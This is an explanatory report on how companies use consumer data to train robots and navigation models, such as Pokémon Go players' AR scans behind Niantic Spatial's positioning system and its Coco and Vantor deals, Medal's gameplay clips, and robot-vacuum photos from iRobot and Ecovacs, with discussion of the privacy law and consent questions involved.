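# Using data from games and consumer apps to train robots and navigation models

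## What does it mean to train a robot on consumer data?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world, as in delivery robots, drones, robot vacuums and self-driving cars. A chatbot that takes in and produces text is not embodied AI. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that already deliver packages, patrol public spaces as guards and care for people in homes for the elderly. Perlo and colleagues also concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent work apart from traditional robotics.

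Developers of robots and navigation models need a great deal of data about places, objects and movements, and some of it comes from people using games and consumer products for other purposes. In the best-known case, players of Pokémon Go, a phone game that overlays digital creatures on the camera's view of the street, filmed public landmarks, and their footage helped to build a positioning system for delivery robots. Other companies have used data from robot vacuums, cars and recordings of video games. People disagree about whether companies are allowed to do this and whether they should, partly because they use the word "training" loosely.

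### What training does

A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. Suppose developers want a model that takes a photograph and returns the spot where the photographer stood. They start with more or less random weights and a collection of photographs for which they already know the answer. The software runs a photograph through the function, obtains a guess, and measures how far the guess lies from the true position. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have shrunk the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. For a single weight *w*, with error *L* and a small step size *η*, the adjustment is:

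*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Developers repeat the adjustment over the whole collection, often many times, until the model also gives good answers for photographs outside it. The EU's AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which is another name for the weights.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the model runs without the photographs. A developer can copy the weights to a thousand robots and keep the photographs on a server or delete them. A company can therefore honour a request to delete a video without changing the model it trained on that video. However, the weights can retain recoverable traces of particular examples.

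### Mapping, training and running

A map does not train anything, but the title of Gioino's (2026) Fortune article on the delivery robots, *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots*, shows how easy it is to confuse mapping with training. A company can do three different things with a player's video.

One way a company can use the video is to store it in a map. Software finds the same feature, such as the corner of a window, in many frames and uses its shifts between frames to calculate where the camera and the window were. The result is a three-dimensional record of one place. A visual positioning system (VPS) works out a device's position and direction by matching its camera's image to that record. The company therefore keeps using the video, or something close to it, whenever a device needs its position at that spot. If the company removed every recording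 of a square and rebuilt the map, devices could no longer find their position there.

Training a general model differs from mapping one place, because footage of one square then affects weights that the company uses everywhere. Brachmann and Prisacariu (2024), who work for Niantic, the company that made Pokémon Go, use a church as an example in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence*. If players have filmed only the front entrance, a map of that church can't help someone standing behind it. A model trained on thousands of other churches could still roughly predict what the back looks like. Signorelli, writing in the magazine Domus, makes the same distinction between Niantic's database of images and a model that predicts what the images don't show.

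The distinction between a stored record of a place and a trained model is somewhat less clear at Niantic. Besides making conventional three-dimensional maps, the company trains small neural networks that each cover a single location, and each network's weights serve as the map of that location.

The remaining use is deployment, which means running the finished software in a customer's machine. In March 2026 Niantic Spatial (2026), which carries on Niantic's mapping business, announced that it would deploy its VPS in the fleet of Coco Robotics, a delivery company. A spokesperson told Gioino that the software compares new images from the robot's camera with stored datasets and returns a position and heading. This can be done without changing any weights or giving Coco a copy of any player's video. The robot needs other software to steer around obstacles such as a pushchair.

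The claim that Pokémon Go players "trained delivery robots" can mean several things. Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, gave Gioino a fairly exact version when he said the company treats player data as "very high-quality ground training data for other lower-quality datasets". On this account, precise scans of a few places help the company build models that can handle poorer images of many places. His claim is narrower than the headline because it is only about training a positioning model.

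### Why developers want the data

*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that language models could be trained on text, code, books and web pages that people had already produced for other purposes. Robotics has no comparable stock of data, because someone has to run a robot or a simulator to produce a record of what the robot's sensors registered, what the robot did and what happened next.

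The standard way to make such records is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and movements. This is slow. One of the landmark public datasets listed in *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) took 50 people twelve months to produce and contains 350 hours. The paper estimates the entire public supply of robot data at about 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg converts the words and images used to train current vision-language models into time and gets roughly 100,000 years. The conversion is rough, since an hour of reading and an hour of arm movement hold different kinds of information, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 for the two totals to match.

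Teleoperated data is also expensive to collect. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, obtained a quote of about $117 for an hour of custom data in China. For North America, they estimate about $290 an hour for labour, with a range of $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions, excluding the cost of the robot and the room. At the Chinese price, 100,000 years of recording would cost roughly $100 billion.

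Recordings of ordinary people can avoid part of this cost. Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another of the same kind on 5,000 hours of robot data. Pretraining is the broad first stage of training, which is followed by a shorter stage on data from the intended robot. After identical second stages, the model pretrained on human video predicted robot actions better, especially in tasks that the second stage had left out. Its error was also still falling as the hours of video increased, which is a good commercial reason to look for more video.

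Simulation is the obvious alternative to recording people, and it has improved quickly. Zhang and colleagues had an AI coding agent rebuild real tasks in a simulator, then used a video model to make the results look like camera footage. An hour of this data cost $107 on average. In 100 trials across five tabletop tasks, robots trained only on the artificial data succeeded 93 times, against 84 for robots trained on the same number of teleoperated examples. The study covered only five tasks, and the method depends on a simulator that can reproduce the skill. Still, the result weakens any argument that developers of robot hands must record people.

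Simulation helps much less with navigation, because a simulated drawer only has to behave like a drawer, while a delivery robot needs data about the actual kerb outside a particular restaurant. Niantic Spatial contrasts a model that predicts a "plausible" street corner with one that is tied to the real location. The company sells the latter, so it has an interest in this distinction, but the distinction is sound. Someone has to visit the real location with a camera, and players had already done so on foot, in places that a mapping car cannot reach.

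### Three ways to obtain it

Some people are paid to record data for training robots. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang describes Micro1, a Californian company with about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries. They strap cameras to their heads while they cook, clean or garden, and together send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Wages in this business run from $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, and the founder of another data company told Yang that only about half of the footage it receives is usable. The business has grown fast. In *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, Shao (2026) reports that a start-up called Memories.ai claims over a million hours from the first month of its recording platform, which is fifty times the public supply of robot data, though of a different kind. Shao notes that the cameras can also capture colleagues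 and passers-by. Unlike the contractors, these people may not know what the video is for.

Other data comes from people who gave it for a different purpose. An AR scan is a short phone video of a real place, with position and motion data, that a player of an augmented-reality game records and uploads. Players choose whether to scan and can keep playing if they decline, but those who do scan may not have robots in mind. Signorelli compares the scans to captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, whose answers have helped train image recognition.

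Machines can also produce data as a by-product of their normal work. A robot vacuum that steers by camera has to take pictures of the living room in order to clean it, and nobody has to submit them. According to Fortune (2026), Coco stores what its delivery robots' cameras and sensors record about fallen scooters and construction sites to alert its other robots to obstacles ahead. Goldberg considers data from robots working in real commercial environments a promising answer to the data shortage. Perlo and colleagues point out that mobile machines can also observe people who then contribute to the training of future models without informed consent. Many of those people are bystanders, meaning people who have accepted no terms but whose body, home or property is recorded by someone else's device.

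These differences rest on the distinction between primary and secondary use. Primary use serves the purpose for which a company collected the data, and secondary use serves any other purpose. When a contractor films the washing-up for Micro1, robot training is the primary use. When a company trains a robot's positioning model on scans that players made for a game, that is a secondary use unless the company had already named such training among its purposes. In that case, people will argue about how clearly it did so.

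Data can be put to a secondary use without being misused. Coco's robots gathered records of pavement hazards to deliver food, and the company has begun to share them with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Few pedestrians would probably object to that. Language models also depend on secondary use, on an enormous scale, and have drawn louder objections.

### The legal terms

The main law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It governs the processing of personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, including collecting it, storing it and training a model on it.

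The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for that processing. Development and deployment can have different controllers. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of European data protection authorities, considers a case where one company develops a model that retains personal data and a second company deploys it as a separate controller. The second company should then check that the first did not process personal data unlawfully to build the model. A robot firm that buys a positioning system may therefore need to check how the system was trained, even if the firm only deploys it.

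Every controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) of the GDPR to process personal data. Consent is the most familiar, but the EDPB stresses that none of the six ranks above the others. Under the principle of purpose limitation, controllers must also collect personal data for specified purposes, and may reuse it for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one.

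The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as breaking a promise to customers about their data.

### What "legitimate" asks

The question of whether it is legitimate to train robots on consumer data can mean whether people agreed to it, whether it is lawful, or whether it is fair, and the answers can differ. A company may act lawfully without anyone's agreement, since consent is only one of six legal bases for using personal data. A player may have accepted terms that do not meet the legal standard for consent. People may also find a use unfair even if they accepted it and the law permits it, because others benefited or because they would never have filmed a fountain to train a machine they dislike.

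In much of the public argument, people answer one of these questions as if it were another. Niantic began its 2024 description of the planned model by noting that scanning is "completely optional" and that merely walking around in its games does not train a model. This is relevant to whether players agreed, but Niantic's note doesn't include a legal basis for using the data or cover passers-by who walked through the shot.

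## What happened to the scans made by Pokémon Go players?

Niantic first asked for scans in Ingress, an older game in which players visit real landmarks called portals. In *Portal Scanning*, a post by the account NianticOfficial, the company invited its most experienced American players to film portals from several angles to help it build three-dimensional maps for later augmented-reality features. Each upload contained the images, the lighting conditions, the time and place, the phone's movements and the specifications of the phone and camera. Statues made the best subjects because players could walk around them. Players could earn a medal for scanning, from bronze for 50 scans to onyx for 6,000. Niantic at first accepted no more than 200 scans from each player every 13 days, so an onyx medal would take over a year at that rate.

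### Scanning comes to Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go came out in 2016 without a scanning feature. Niantic announced one on 26 May 2020, in Pokémon GO's *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning coming to AR functionality* (2020). Players who opted in could upload videos of up to ten seconds showing PokéStops and Gyms, the real landmarks where they collect items and hold battles. Niantic offered the feature to players at level 40 in early June and extended it to level 20 on 9 September.

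Taylor (2026), in the Guardian article *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, both say the scanning began in 2021. The game's own posts show that it began in 2020. The mistake probably comes from a later feature, which Pokémon GO's *Power up PokéStops to receive better rewards and create new AR experiences* describes as a new use for scanning tasks from the year before.

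Players at first got no reward for scanning, and few were keen on it, the German gaming site Mein-MMO reported in *You will now be rewarded for AR mapping in Pokémon GO* (2020). Niantic then introduced "AR Mapping tasks", which started on 20 October 2020 and gave players useful items and strong Pokémon (Pokémon GO, 2020). At an event that year, cities competed to complete the most tasks. With a feature added in 2021, 5, 10 or 25 scans of a PokéStop improved the rewards for everyone who visited it, including players who never scanned. The fan site Pokémon GO Hub recalls, in *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?*, that Niantic had to ban people from pointing their phones at the ground, which they were evidently doing for the rewards rather than to help build a map.

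Niantic told players that it was making a map. In the May 2020 announcement, it wrote that the videos would help "improve the game's overall AR experiences". On its company blog the same day, in *Reality Blending and PokéStop Scanning Come to Pokémon GO* (2020), it described a 3-D map for "games and future apps" that phones and future headsets could read. Neither post mentioned robots. In both, Niantic said it would automatically blur faces and number plates and would not tie the videos to player accounts.

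### How a scan becomes a position

A VPS returns a device's position and direction, together called its pose. Niantic's *VPS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains how the company built a VPS for phones.

The process starts with a scan, which combines video with motion data from the phone's accelerometer and position data from its GPS receiver. The accelerometer data helps establish how far the phone moved between frames, which gives the scene its scale. Video alone can't establish scale, because a model fountain can look exactly like the real one on film. GPS gives the scene's approximate location.

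Niantic needed at least ten usable scans of a place before it would build a map, with at least five hours between the oldest and the newest. This gap made the map more likely to cover different light and weather. An algorithm chose most of the scans for building the map and held back a few to test it.

The conventional way to build the map, by following features from frame to frame, is called structure from motion. The software knows where each feature appears in each picture, but it doesn't know where the feature is in the world or where the camera was. It searches for the set of positions that best explains all the pictures at once:

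minimise Σ ‖ *x*ᵢⱼ − π(*R*ᵢ*X*ⱼ + *t*ᵢ) ‖²

*X*ⱼ is the position of feature *j* in the world, *R*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ describe the camera's direction and position for frame *i*, and π describes how the lens projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat image. The expression in brackets predicts where the feature should appear in the frame, and *x*ᵢⱼ is where it actually appears. The software adjusts all the unknowns to make the sum of the squared distances between the predicted and actual positions as small as possible. This produces a cloud of points in space and the camera's position and direction for every frame.

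Niantic's small neural networks each cover a single place. Given a patch of a photograph, a network predicts the real-world position of whatever the patch shows. According to Brachmann and Prisacariu, it can compress thousands of images of a place into its weights.

Finding a position on an existing map is much easier than building the map. The device sends a picture and its GPS reading. The service uses the GPS reading to choose the right map, then gets the positions of the features in the picture from that map. Every *X* in the formula above is then known, so the software only has to solve for a single *R* and *t*.

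The device has moved by the time it receives its position. A robot at walking pace covers about 70 centimetres in half a second, so a position accurate to the centimetre would be useless without a correction. The device therefore tracks its own movement while it waits and adds that to the position it receives.

Niantic merges players' scans of a place into a map in which no part corresponds to one player's video. Players therefore can't tell from the map what happened to a particular scan. To add new footage, Niantic has to build a new map from the old and new scans together.

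### The large geospatial model

On 12 November 2024, Niantic announced plans for a "large geospatial model" that would combine what its separate local networks had learned, to cover angles that nobody had filmed. The company named robotics and autonomous systems among the possible uses. By then, players had been scanning PokéStops for more than four years.

Brachmann and Prisacariu gave these figures for the system that already existed:

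| | Niantic's figure, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Places scanned | 10 million |
| Places where the VPS worked | over 1 million |
| New scans | about 1 million a week |
| Images in each scan | hundreds |
| Local neural networks trained | over 50 million |
| Weights in all the networks together | over 150 trillion |
| Accuracy | "centimeter-level" |

The 150 trillion weights come to about three million for each network, which is small by current standards. The system worked at only about a tenth of the places that people had scanned. The accuracy is Niantic's own claim, and the announcement includes no error rates or test conditions. Brachmann and Prisacariu admit that a local network can only locate views similar to those it was trained on, so the claim can't hold for every view of every place.

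They cite a network called MicKey as evidence that the larger plan could work. MicKey compares two photographs and calculates how the cameras were positioned relative to each other, even if they faced each other. Niantic trained it on a "tiny fraction" of its data, a portion it had already released to academic researchers.

The announcement drew attention to the source of the data. Carter (2024) wrote about the players' role on 20 November in *Niantic's new AI model may have been built by unaware Pokémon Go*, and two days later added Niantic's confirmation that the VPS uses scans from players who opted in.

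The question of military use came up even sooner, on 14 November, when Brian McClendon, then Niantic's senior vice president of engineering, spoke at an event held by Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists. Nick Waters, a Bellingcat analyst and former British Army officer, asked him about it after the talk. McClendon replied that if a use was specific to the military and was "adding amplitude to war, then that's definitely an issue", 404 Media reported.

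### The sale of the games

Niantic split in two in 2025. In *Moving to a New Home with Scopely*, Wu (2025) told players that Pokémon Go was moving to Scopely, a games company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns through Savvy Games Group. Scopely paid $3.5 billion for Niantic's games business, and according to DroneXL the deal closed in late May.

The mapping business became a separate company, Niantic Spatial, under Niantic's founder, John Hanke. It started with $250 million, as the trade site PocketGamer.biz reports in *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*. Niantic Spatial kept ownership of the scans players had made in Pokémon Go, which Scopely now runs.

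Scopely invested in the new company, Niantic Spatial, according to the photography site PetaPixel's *Pokémon GO Players Helped Build a 30 Billion AR Image Map* (2026). Pokémon GO Hub's claim that the two have no affiliation is therefore too strong. Data from the game also kept going to Niantic's mapping work for a while after the sale, as Michael Steranka, who works on Pokémon Go, confirmed in an interview cited by Pokémon GO Hub.

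Pokémon GO dropped its scanning tasks at the start of the June 2026 season, Mein-MMO reported in *Pokémon GO quietly removes an annoying feature in the game* (2026). The new battle season began on 2 June, according to Pokémon GO's *GO Battle League* (2026). Players could now earn one popular item, previously a reward for scanning, by catching 50 Pokémon.

Niantic Spatial later told Kotaku that ending both scanning and data sharing was part of the "transition planning" for the move to Scopely. It did not say when the sharing stopped. For some period after May 2025, then, people playing a Scopely game were still supplying data to Niantic Spatial.

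### Coco and the figure of 30 billion images

Niantic Spatial announced its deal with Coco Robotics in March 2026, though DroneXL dates it a year too early. Coco's delivery robots already worked in several American cities and in Helsinki. According to the Dutch news site NL Times in *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026), each robot has four cameras, and Niantic Spatial claims its VPS lets the robots navigate with centimetre-level precision.

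The company has been open about the link between the game and the robots. McClendon, by then its chief technology officer, said in Science News Explores' *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities* that players who made scans had helped build "technology that will now begin to guide real robots". Hanke said that making Pikachu run around realistically and getting Coco's robot through the world safely were "the same problem".

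It's harder to say how much the robots rely on players' scans today. Niantic Spatial told Fortune that it built the first version of the VPS from scans made in games, but that "no single source defines the model", which increasingly learns from data produced by business customers. It didn't say how much of the data comes from each source. Its account is plausible, since players mostly filmed landmarks and a delivery route consists largely of the pavement between them. But the company is under criticism, which gives it a reason to emphasize its newer sources.

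Much of the coverage relied on a figure of 30 billion, but outlets described it differently. Popular Science's *‘Pokémon Go’ players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images* attributes all of the images to Pokémon Go users, while PetaPixel attributes them to several Niantic games, including Pikmin Bloom and Monster Hunter Now. NL Times and DroneXL refer to 30 billion scans rather than images.

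The figure of 30 billion scans can't be right, because players would have needed nearly 600 years to make that many at the 2024 rate of a million a week. Thirty billion images is quite possible, since every scan contains hundreds of them. At 200 images per scan, that would be 150 million scans, or about three years' worth at the same rate. Fortune also counts images and scans separately, reporting "billions of posed images and hundreds of millions of real-world scans". A posed image is one for which the camera's position and direction are known.

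Niantic's published image total also can't safely be credited to Pokémon Go alone. Niantic's FAQ lists Ingress, an app called Wayfarer, outside developers and professional surveyors as other sources of scans, and Brachmann and Prisacariu add Scaniverse, the company's own scanning app. The coverage contains no breakdown of the total by source.

The number of players who uploaded scans is just as uncertain, but it must be much smaller than the number who installed the game. NL Times writes that the scans came from hundreds of millions of players. The game certainly had that many, as Taylor cites a company figure of more than 800 million downloads by 2018. But those downloads took place before players could scan PokéStops, and the feature was limited at launch to experienced players who opted in.

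### Playing and scanning

Not everyone who played Pokémon Go made scans, and the most common mistake in the coverage is to assume that they did. PetaPixel describes players "continuing to grab visual data while chasing Pokémon", and Popular Science writes that the time people spent wandering around with the game will now help robots deliver food.

To make a scan, a player had to deliberately open a PokéStop's page, choose the scan option, agree to take part if it was their first scan, record while walking around the object, and upload the result. When Niantic introduced the mapping tasks, children's accounts did not have them. The rewards for scanning also support Niantic's statement that ordinary play trains no model, because the company would have had little reason to offer them if it were already collecting the view from every player's camera.

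A VPS can only locate a phone if the phone sends it a picture. In 2024 Niantic was testing a feature that used the VPS to let players leave a Pokémon at an exact spot for others to find. Players using that feature would also have sent Niantic a camera image, without making a scan. Niantic explains in its FAQ what the service does with the image when it receives it, but not whether the company keeps it.

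Players who scanned had good reason to know that they were helping to make a map, so the word "unknowingly", which appears in several headlines and articles, can mislead. Science News Explores points out that Niantic told players it would use their scans to develop new technology. But in 2020 they could not have known from Niantic's announcements that the map would guide delivery robots. The terms they accepted, which a later section examines, were broader than those announcements.

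### The agreement with Vantor

Vantor (2025) announced a partnership with Niantic Spatial on 16 December 2025, three months before the Coco deal. Vantor, which was called Maxar Intelligence until October 2025, sells satellite imagery and related software. DroneXL reports that Vantor holds a $70 million contract connected with the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

Vantor and Niantic Spatial want to help machines and people find their position where GPS doesn't work. An enemy can jam GPS by drowning out the satellite signals or spoof it by sending false ones. Vantor already sells software called Raptor, which locates a drone by comparing its camera's view with a 3D model of the terrain. Niantic Spatial would do the same for users on the ground. If both systems use the same coordinates, a person on the street can send an exact location to a drone overhead without a satellite signal.

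Under this division of work, Vantor's own terrain data would locate the drone, and Niantic Spatial's model would locate the person or vehicle below. This split suits the scans, since players filmed them at head height and such footage is of limited use to an aircraft. Headlines about Pokémon Go scans guiding military drones are therefore oversimplified. The scans relate more to the ground half of the system, although the drone would benefit from sharing coordinates with it.

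The press release mentions drones, vehicles and AR glasses, but not weapons or armies. However, Niantic Spatial's Q&A about the project lists a "soldier-borne device" among the things that could use the system, and Taylor quotes Peter Wilczynski, Vantor's chief product officer, on the needs of "the modern battle space". Military use is clearly part of the plan. Vantor scheduled field tests for early 2026, but in June both companies told Taylor that the partnership was still in its early stages.

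The press release presents McClendon as a supporter of the project, thirteen months after he spoke of "adding amplitude to war." He may see a difference between locating soldiers and amplifying a war, but the release doesn't address it.

DroneXL traces the military connection back to Keyhole, a mapping firm that Hanke ran before Niantic. In 2003 Keyhole took money from In-Q-Tel, an investment fund financed by the CIA, and its services supported American troops in Iraq. Google bought the firm the next year. This history shows that Niantic's founder had worked with defence customers, but it is poor evidence that Niantic designed the game's scanning for them, since the company added scanning to Pokémon Go 17 years after that investment.

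### What the companies have confirmed

Few players noticed the Vantor agreement until June 2026, when the Dutch newspaper Trouw connected it to their scans. NL Times summarised the article in English on 6 June, four days after the scanning tasks disappeared from the game. The removal was therefore not a response to the published story, although Trouw had already been asking Niantic Spatial about the Coco deal.

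According to NL Times, Vantor denied that it would use Pokémon Go data directly, but would not confirm whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. Niantic Spatial had earlier told Trouw that the scans trained an "early version" of its model. Asked about the defence partnership, the company said it had "no new information to share". NL Times softened its report within three hours. *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (2026), the revised version, says only that players "allegedly" contributed without knowing it.

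As the story spread, Niantic Spatial gave Kotaku a fuller reply. It said that players had submitted their scans voluntarily, that the scans were "one component" in training its models, and that sharing them was not part of the agreement with Vantor. It also said that the models are "not a copy of or a means of accessing the underlying scans". (Whether a trained model can still contain personal data is a question for a later section.)

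Niantic Spatial added that the scans showed public points of interest, such as statues and fountains. But Floris De Hingh, who started playing in 2016, told Trouw that he had also recorded the inside of his apartment. Niantic asked for scans of public places, but it may also have received others. Nobody has shown whether De Hingh's footage passed the quality checks or went into a map.

Most of the denials concern the transfer of data, but critics mainly worry that Vantor could benefit from the scans without ever receiving one. Pokémon GO Hub makes this point well, writing that the question is not whether Vantor has a folder of raw scans. But the site goes too far in stating that Niantic Spatial built a model from scans alone and that Vantor has access to it. Niantic Spatial says it used several sources, and Vantor's press release describes a plan to integrate two systems without specifying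 who gets access to what.

Even so, the companies' own statements establish most of the connection. Niantic wrote in 2024 that it used players' scans to help build its large geospatial model. In the Vantor press release, McClendon says that "our Large Geospatial Model" lets the combined system work without GPS. On 12 June 2026, Taylor reported that Niantic and Vantor had both confirmed that Pokémon Go scans helped to train Niantic's foundation models, the general models on which it builds its products. Vantor's confirmation covered Niantic's models in general. Six days earlier, NL Times had reported that Vantor would not discuss the model it meant to deploy.

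It is unclear how much the players contributed. In Trouw's article, the TU Delft ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven argued that the system "would never have progressed so quickly" without the scans. He also said that the players' contribution to military applications was perhaps minimal. Both claims could be true, since early data can speed up a project and still account for little of the finished product. But neither is based on a measurement. To measure the contribution, Niantic Spatial would have to train the model with and without the scans and compare the results.

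How much the scans affect the current model also depends on what "early version" means. If Niantic Spatial developed the current model by training the early one further, the scans still influence the weights that Vantor's customers might use. If it started again with other data, the scans' influence could be slight or indirect, for instance because engineers had used them to check or align the newer images. Niantic Spatial did not say in its June statements which it had done.

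## Which other consumer products supply training data for robots?

Niantic had to persuade players to film objects such as statues. Other companies get recordings from products that people already use for other reasons, such as an app for sharing video game clips, a vacuum that photographs the floor or a car with cameras on every side. Some of these companies openly train machines on the recordings. Others only plan to train robots on them, or could do so.

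### Gameplay clips

Medal is an app for saving and sharing short recordings of computer games. It has more than 17 million players a month, who are on course to upload three billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). Medal's sister company, General Intuition, trains AI models on the clips.

The clips are worth a lot of money. Dina (2026), in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*, reports that General Intuition rejected a $500 million bid from OpenAI for the data. Investors put $320 million into General Intuition in June 2026 and another $220 million in September, when they valued it at $6.2 billion, nearly three times the earlier figure. (Mobilegamer.biz dates the $320 million round to January, but the trade press covered it as news in June.)

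Players and investors heard different accounts of the project. Medal told its users in a blog post that General Intuition was working on agents that make decisions within worlds, "more akin to bots for finding bugs and analyzing performance". But General Intuition said it would spend its June funding on models that act "in virtual and physical environments", according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026). Someone who read only Medal's post could reasonably have expected a tool for game studios. The post also used the phrase "spatial intelligence", which is broad enough to cover robots, though few players would have read it that way.

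General Intuition is also testing world models, which predict how a scene will change after each action, so that an agent can practise in the predicted scene instead of a real place. The company trains models on players' clips, but using them in robots is so far only a stated aim, and a funding announcement is not evidence that the training will work on robots.

If the average clip lasted only 15 seconds, three billion clips would total 12.5 million hours, more than 600 times Ma and colleagues' estimate of the public supply of robot data. But training a model to act requires both a record of what happened on the screen and the keys the player pressed, and a clip doesn't necessarily include the keys.

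### What a robot can learn from a game

*D2E* ("Desktop to Embodied AI"; Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is the best public evidence that a model can learn something about moving a robot's arm from people playing games like Minecraft. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month, using software that logged the screen, keyboard and mouse together. That is about 40 times as many hours per person per month as in the 50-person robot dataset mentioned earlier.

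The researchers also wanted to use gameplay videos from YouTube, which don't include the player's key presses. They trained an inverse dynamics model, which works backwards from a change on the screen to the action that caused it. Its training goal was roughly this:

maximise Σ log *P*( *a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₊ₖ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁ )

Here *a*ₜ is what the player did at time *t*, each *o* is an image of the screen, and *k* is how far ahead the model may look. The sum grows as the model gives a higher probability to what the players did. The model needs to look ahead because a character jumps only after the player has pressed the key. Without future video, it got 39% of key presses right on average across six games, compared with 73% when it could see a tenth of a second ahead.

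Training the model cost only about $800 in computing. The finished model then labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube videos from 20 games. The researchers chose videos with permissive licences. The labels contain many errors. The model correctly identified between 61% and 86% of key presses in games from its training data. Without further training, it correctly identified 48% and 28% in two games that were not in that data.

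Choi and colleagues then took a small vision-language model with a billion weights and pretrained it on gameplay before training it on robot tasks. They compared it with the same model without the gameplay stage. These are the success rates:

| Test | No gameplay | 259 hours of recorded play | Recorded play plus YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
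| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm putting a cube in a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The 96.6% for manipulation and the 83.3% for navigation come from two differently trained versions of the model, although the paper's summary presents them as results of one model trained on more than 1,300 hours. The version that scored 96.6% had no YouTube data, and adding that data lowered the score. Choi and colleagues think that precise examples matter more than a large number of them for handling objects. For navigation, the carefully recorded play made no difference to the total, while the much larger and sloppier YouTube collection added eight points.

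Most of the improvement on LIBERO came from long tasks with several steps, where success rose from 54% to 94%. The model trained without gameplay already scored above 93% in the other three categories. This fits better with the researchers' suggestion that games teach a model to carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal than with the idea that a model picks up fine motor skills from mouse movements.

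The evidence from real robots is much more limited. Each version made 30 attempts at moving the cube, so 70% and 80% correspond to 21 and 24 successes, a difference that could easily be luck. All the versions had also trained on 208 demonstrations with the actual arm, so the gameplay only supplemented the robot data.

The study gives General Intuition's investors some reason for optimism, especially about navigation, but none of the data came from Medal, so it doesn't show what the company's own models can do. Choi and colleagues also picked gameplay because they consider it "largely free of personally identifiable content". That is true of most of what appears on a game screen, though a clip shared among friends may also include usernames or voices.

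### The pictures from iRobot's test homes

Robot vacuums are nearly the opposite case, because pictures of floors are clearly useful for training a vacuum but also show people's homes. iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, wanted its J7 series to recognise objects. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports that development versions of the vacuum took pictures in real homes in 2020, and that iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that hires workers around the world to label training data. The workers mark and name the objects in each picture, and the model learns from these labels.

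Labellers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of the pictures, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet, in social media groups where they talked about their work. The story broke in December 2022. Nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection came forward for MIT Technology Review's follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

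Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, replied that the pictures, including the one taken in a bathroom, came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. iRobot collected the pictures to train its object recognition and used them for that purpose, so this wasn't a secondary use of the data. The testers had explicitly accepted "machine learning and object detection" as a use of their data.

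The testers hadn't clearly agreed to let strangers abroad look at the pictures. Half a dozen of them gave the magazine copies of a general agreement of about 1,300 words that they had signed between 2019 and 2022. In it, iRobot promised to vet outside companies and hold them to strict confidentiality, but it did not mention that people would view and label personal images. James Baussmann, a spokesperson for iRobot, said that tests involving such labelling had additional terms. iRobot declined to share the agreements covering the 15 leaked pictures, so outsiders can't check what those testers had read.

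How much the testers understood depended largely on what they already knew about AI. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, expected people to tag the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly. He still objected to a system that let a contractor export the images. Another tester had assumed that iRobot would look at recordings only to investigate a fault. Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products, expected some human review but was surprised by how much there was.

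The testers who spoke to the magazine had received gift cards worth $30 to $120 and had to return the vacuums. Other members of their households had not necessarily signed anything. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected that iRobot left one person to confirm the consent of everyone in the home. iRobot encouraged testers to remove sensitive things from the robot's path, "including children", but toddlers are hard to keep out of the way.

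iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures, and says it notified the people who appeared in them. The participants who contacted the magazine had received no notice at all.

### Ecovacs and its customers

Ecovacs, a Chinese manufacturer of robot vacuums, has collected pictures from customers. *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, describes one way this works. When the vacuum meets an object it can't identify, it takes a photo and asks the owner for permission to share it. If the owner agrees and Ecovacs' own AI can't identify the object either, employees of the company's affiliates in China look at the photo. Ecovacs says it blurs areas where its software detects the shape of a human body.

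In principle, this is a fairly good procedure, because the owner decides about a particular photo when the reason for sharing it is obvious. The blurring is less reassuring, since it works only if the software detects the person, and it wouldn't hide a letter on the floor.

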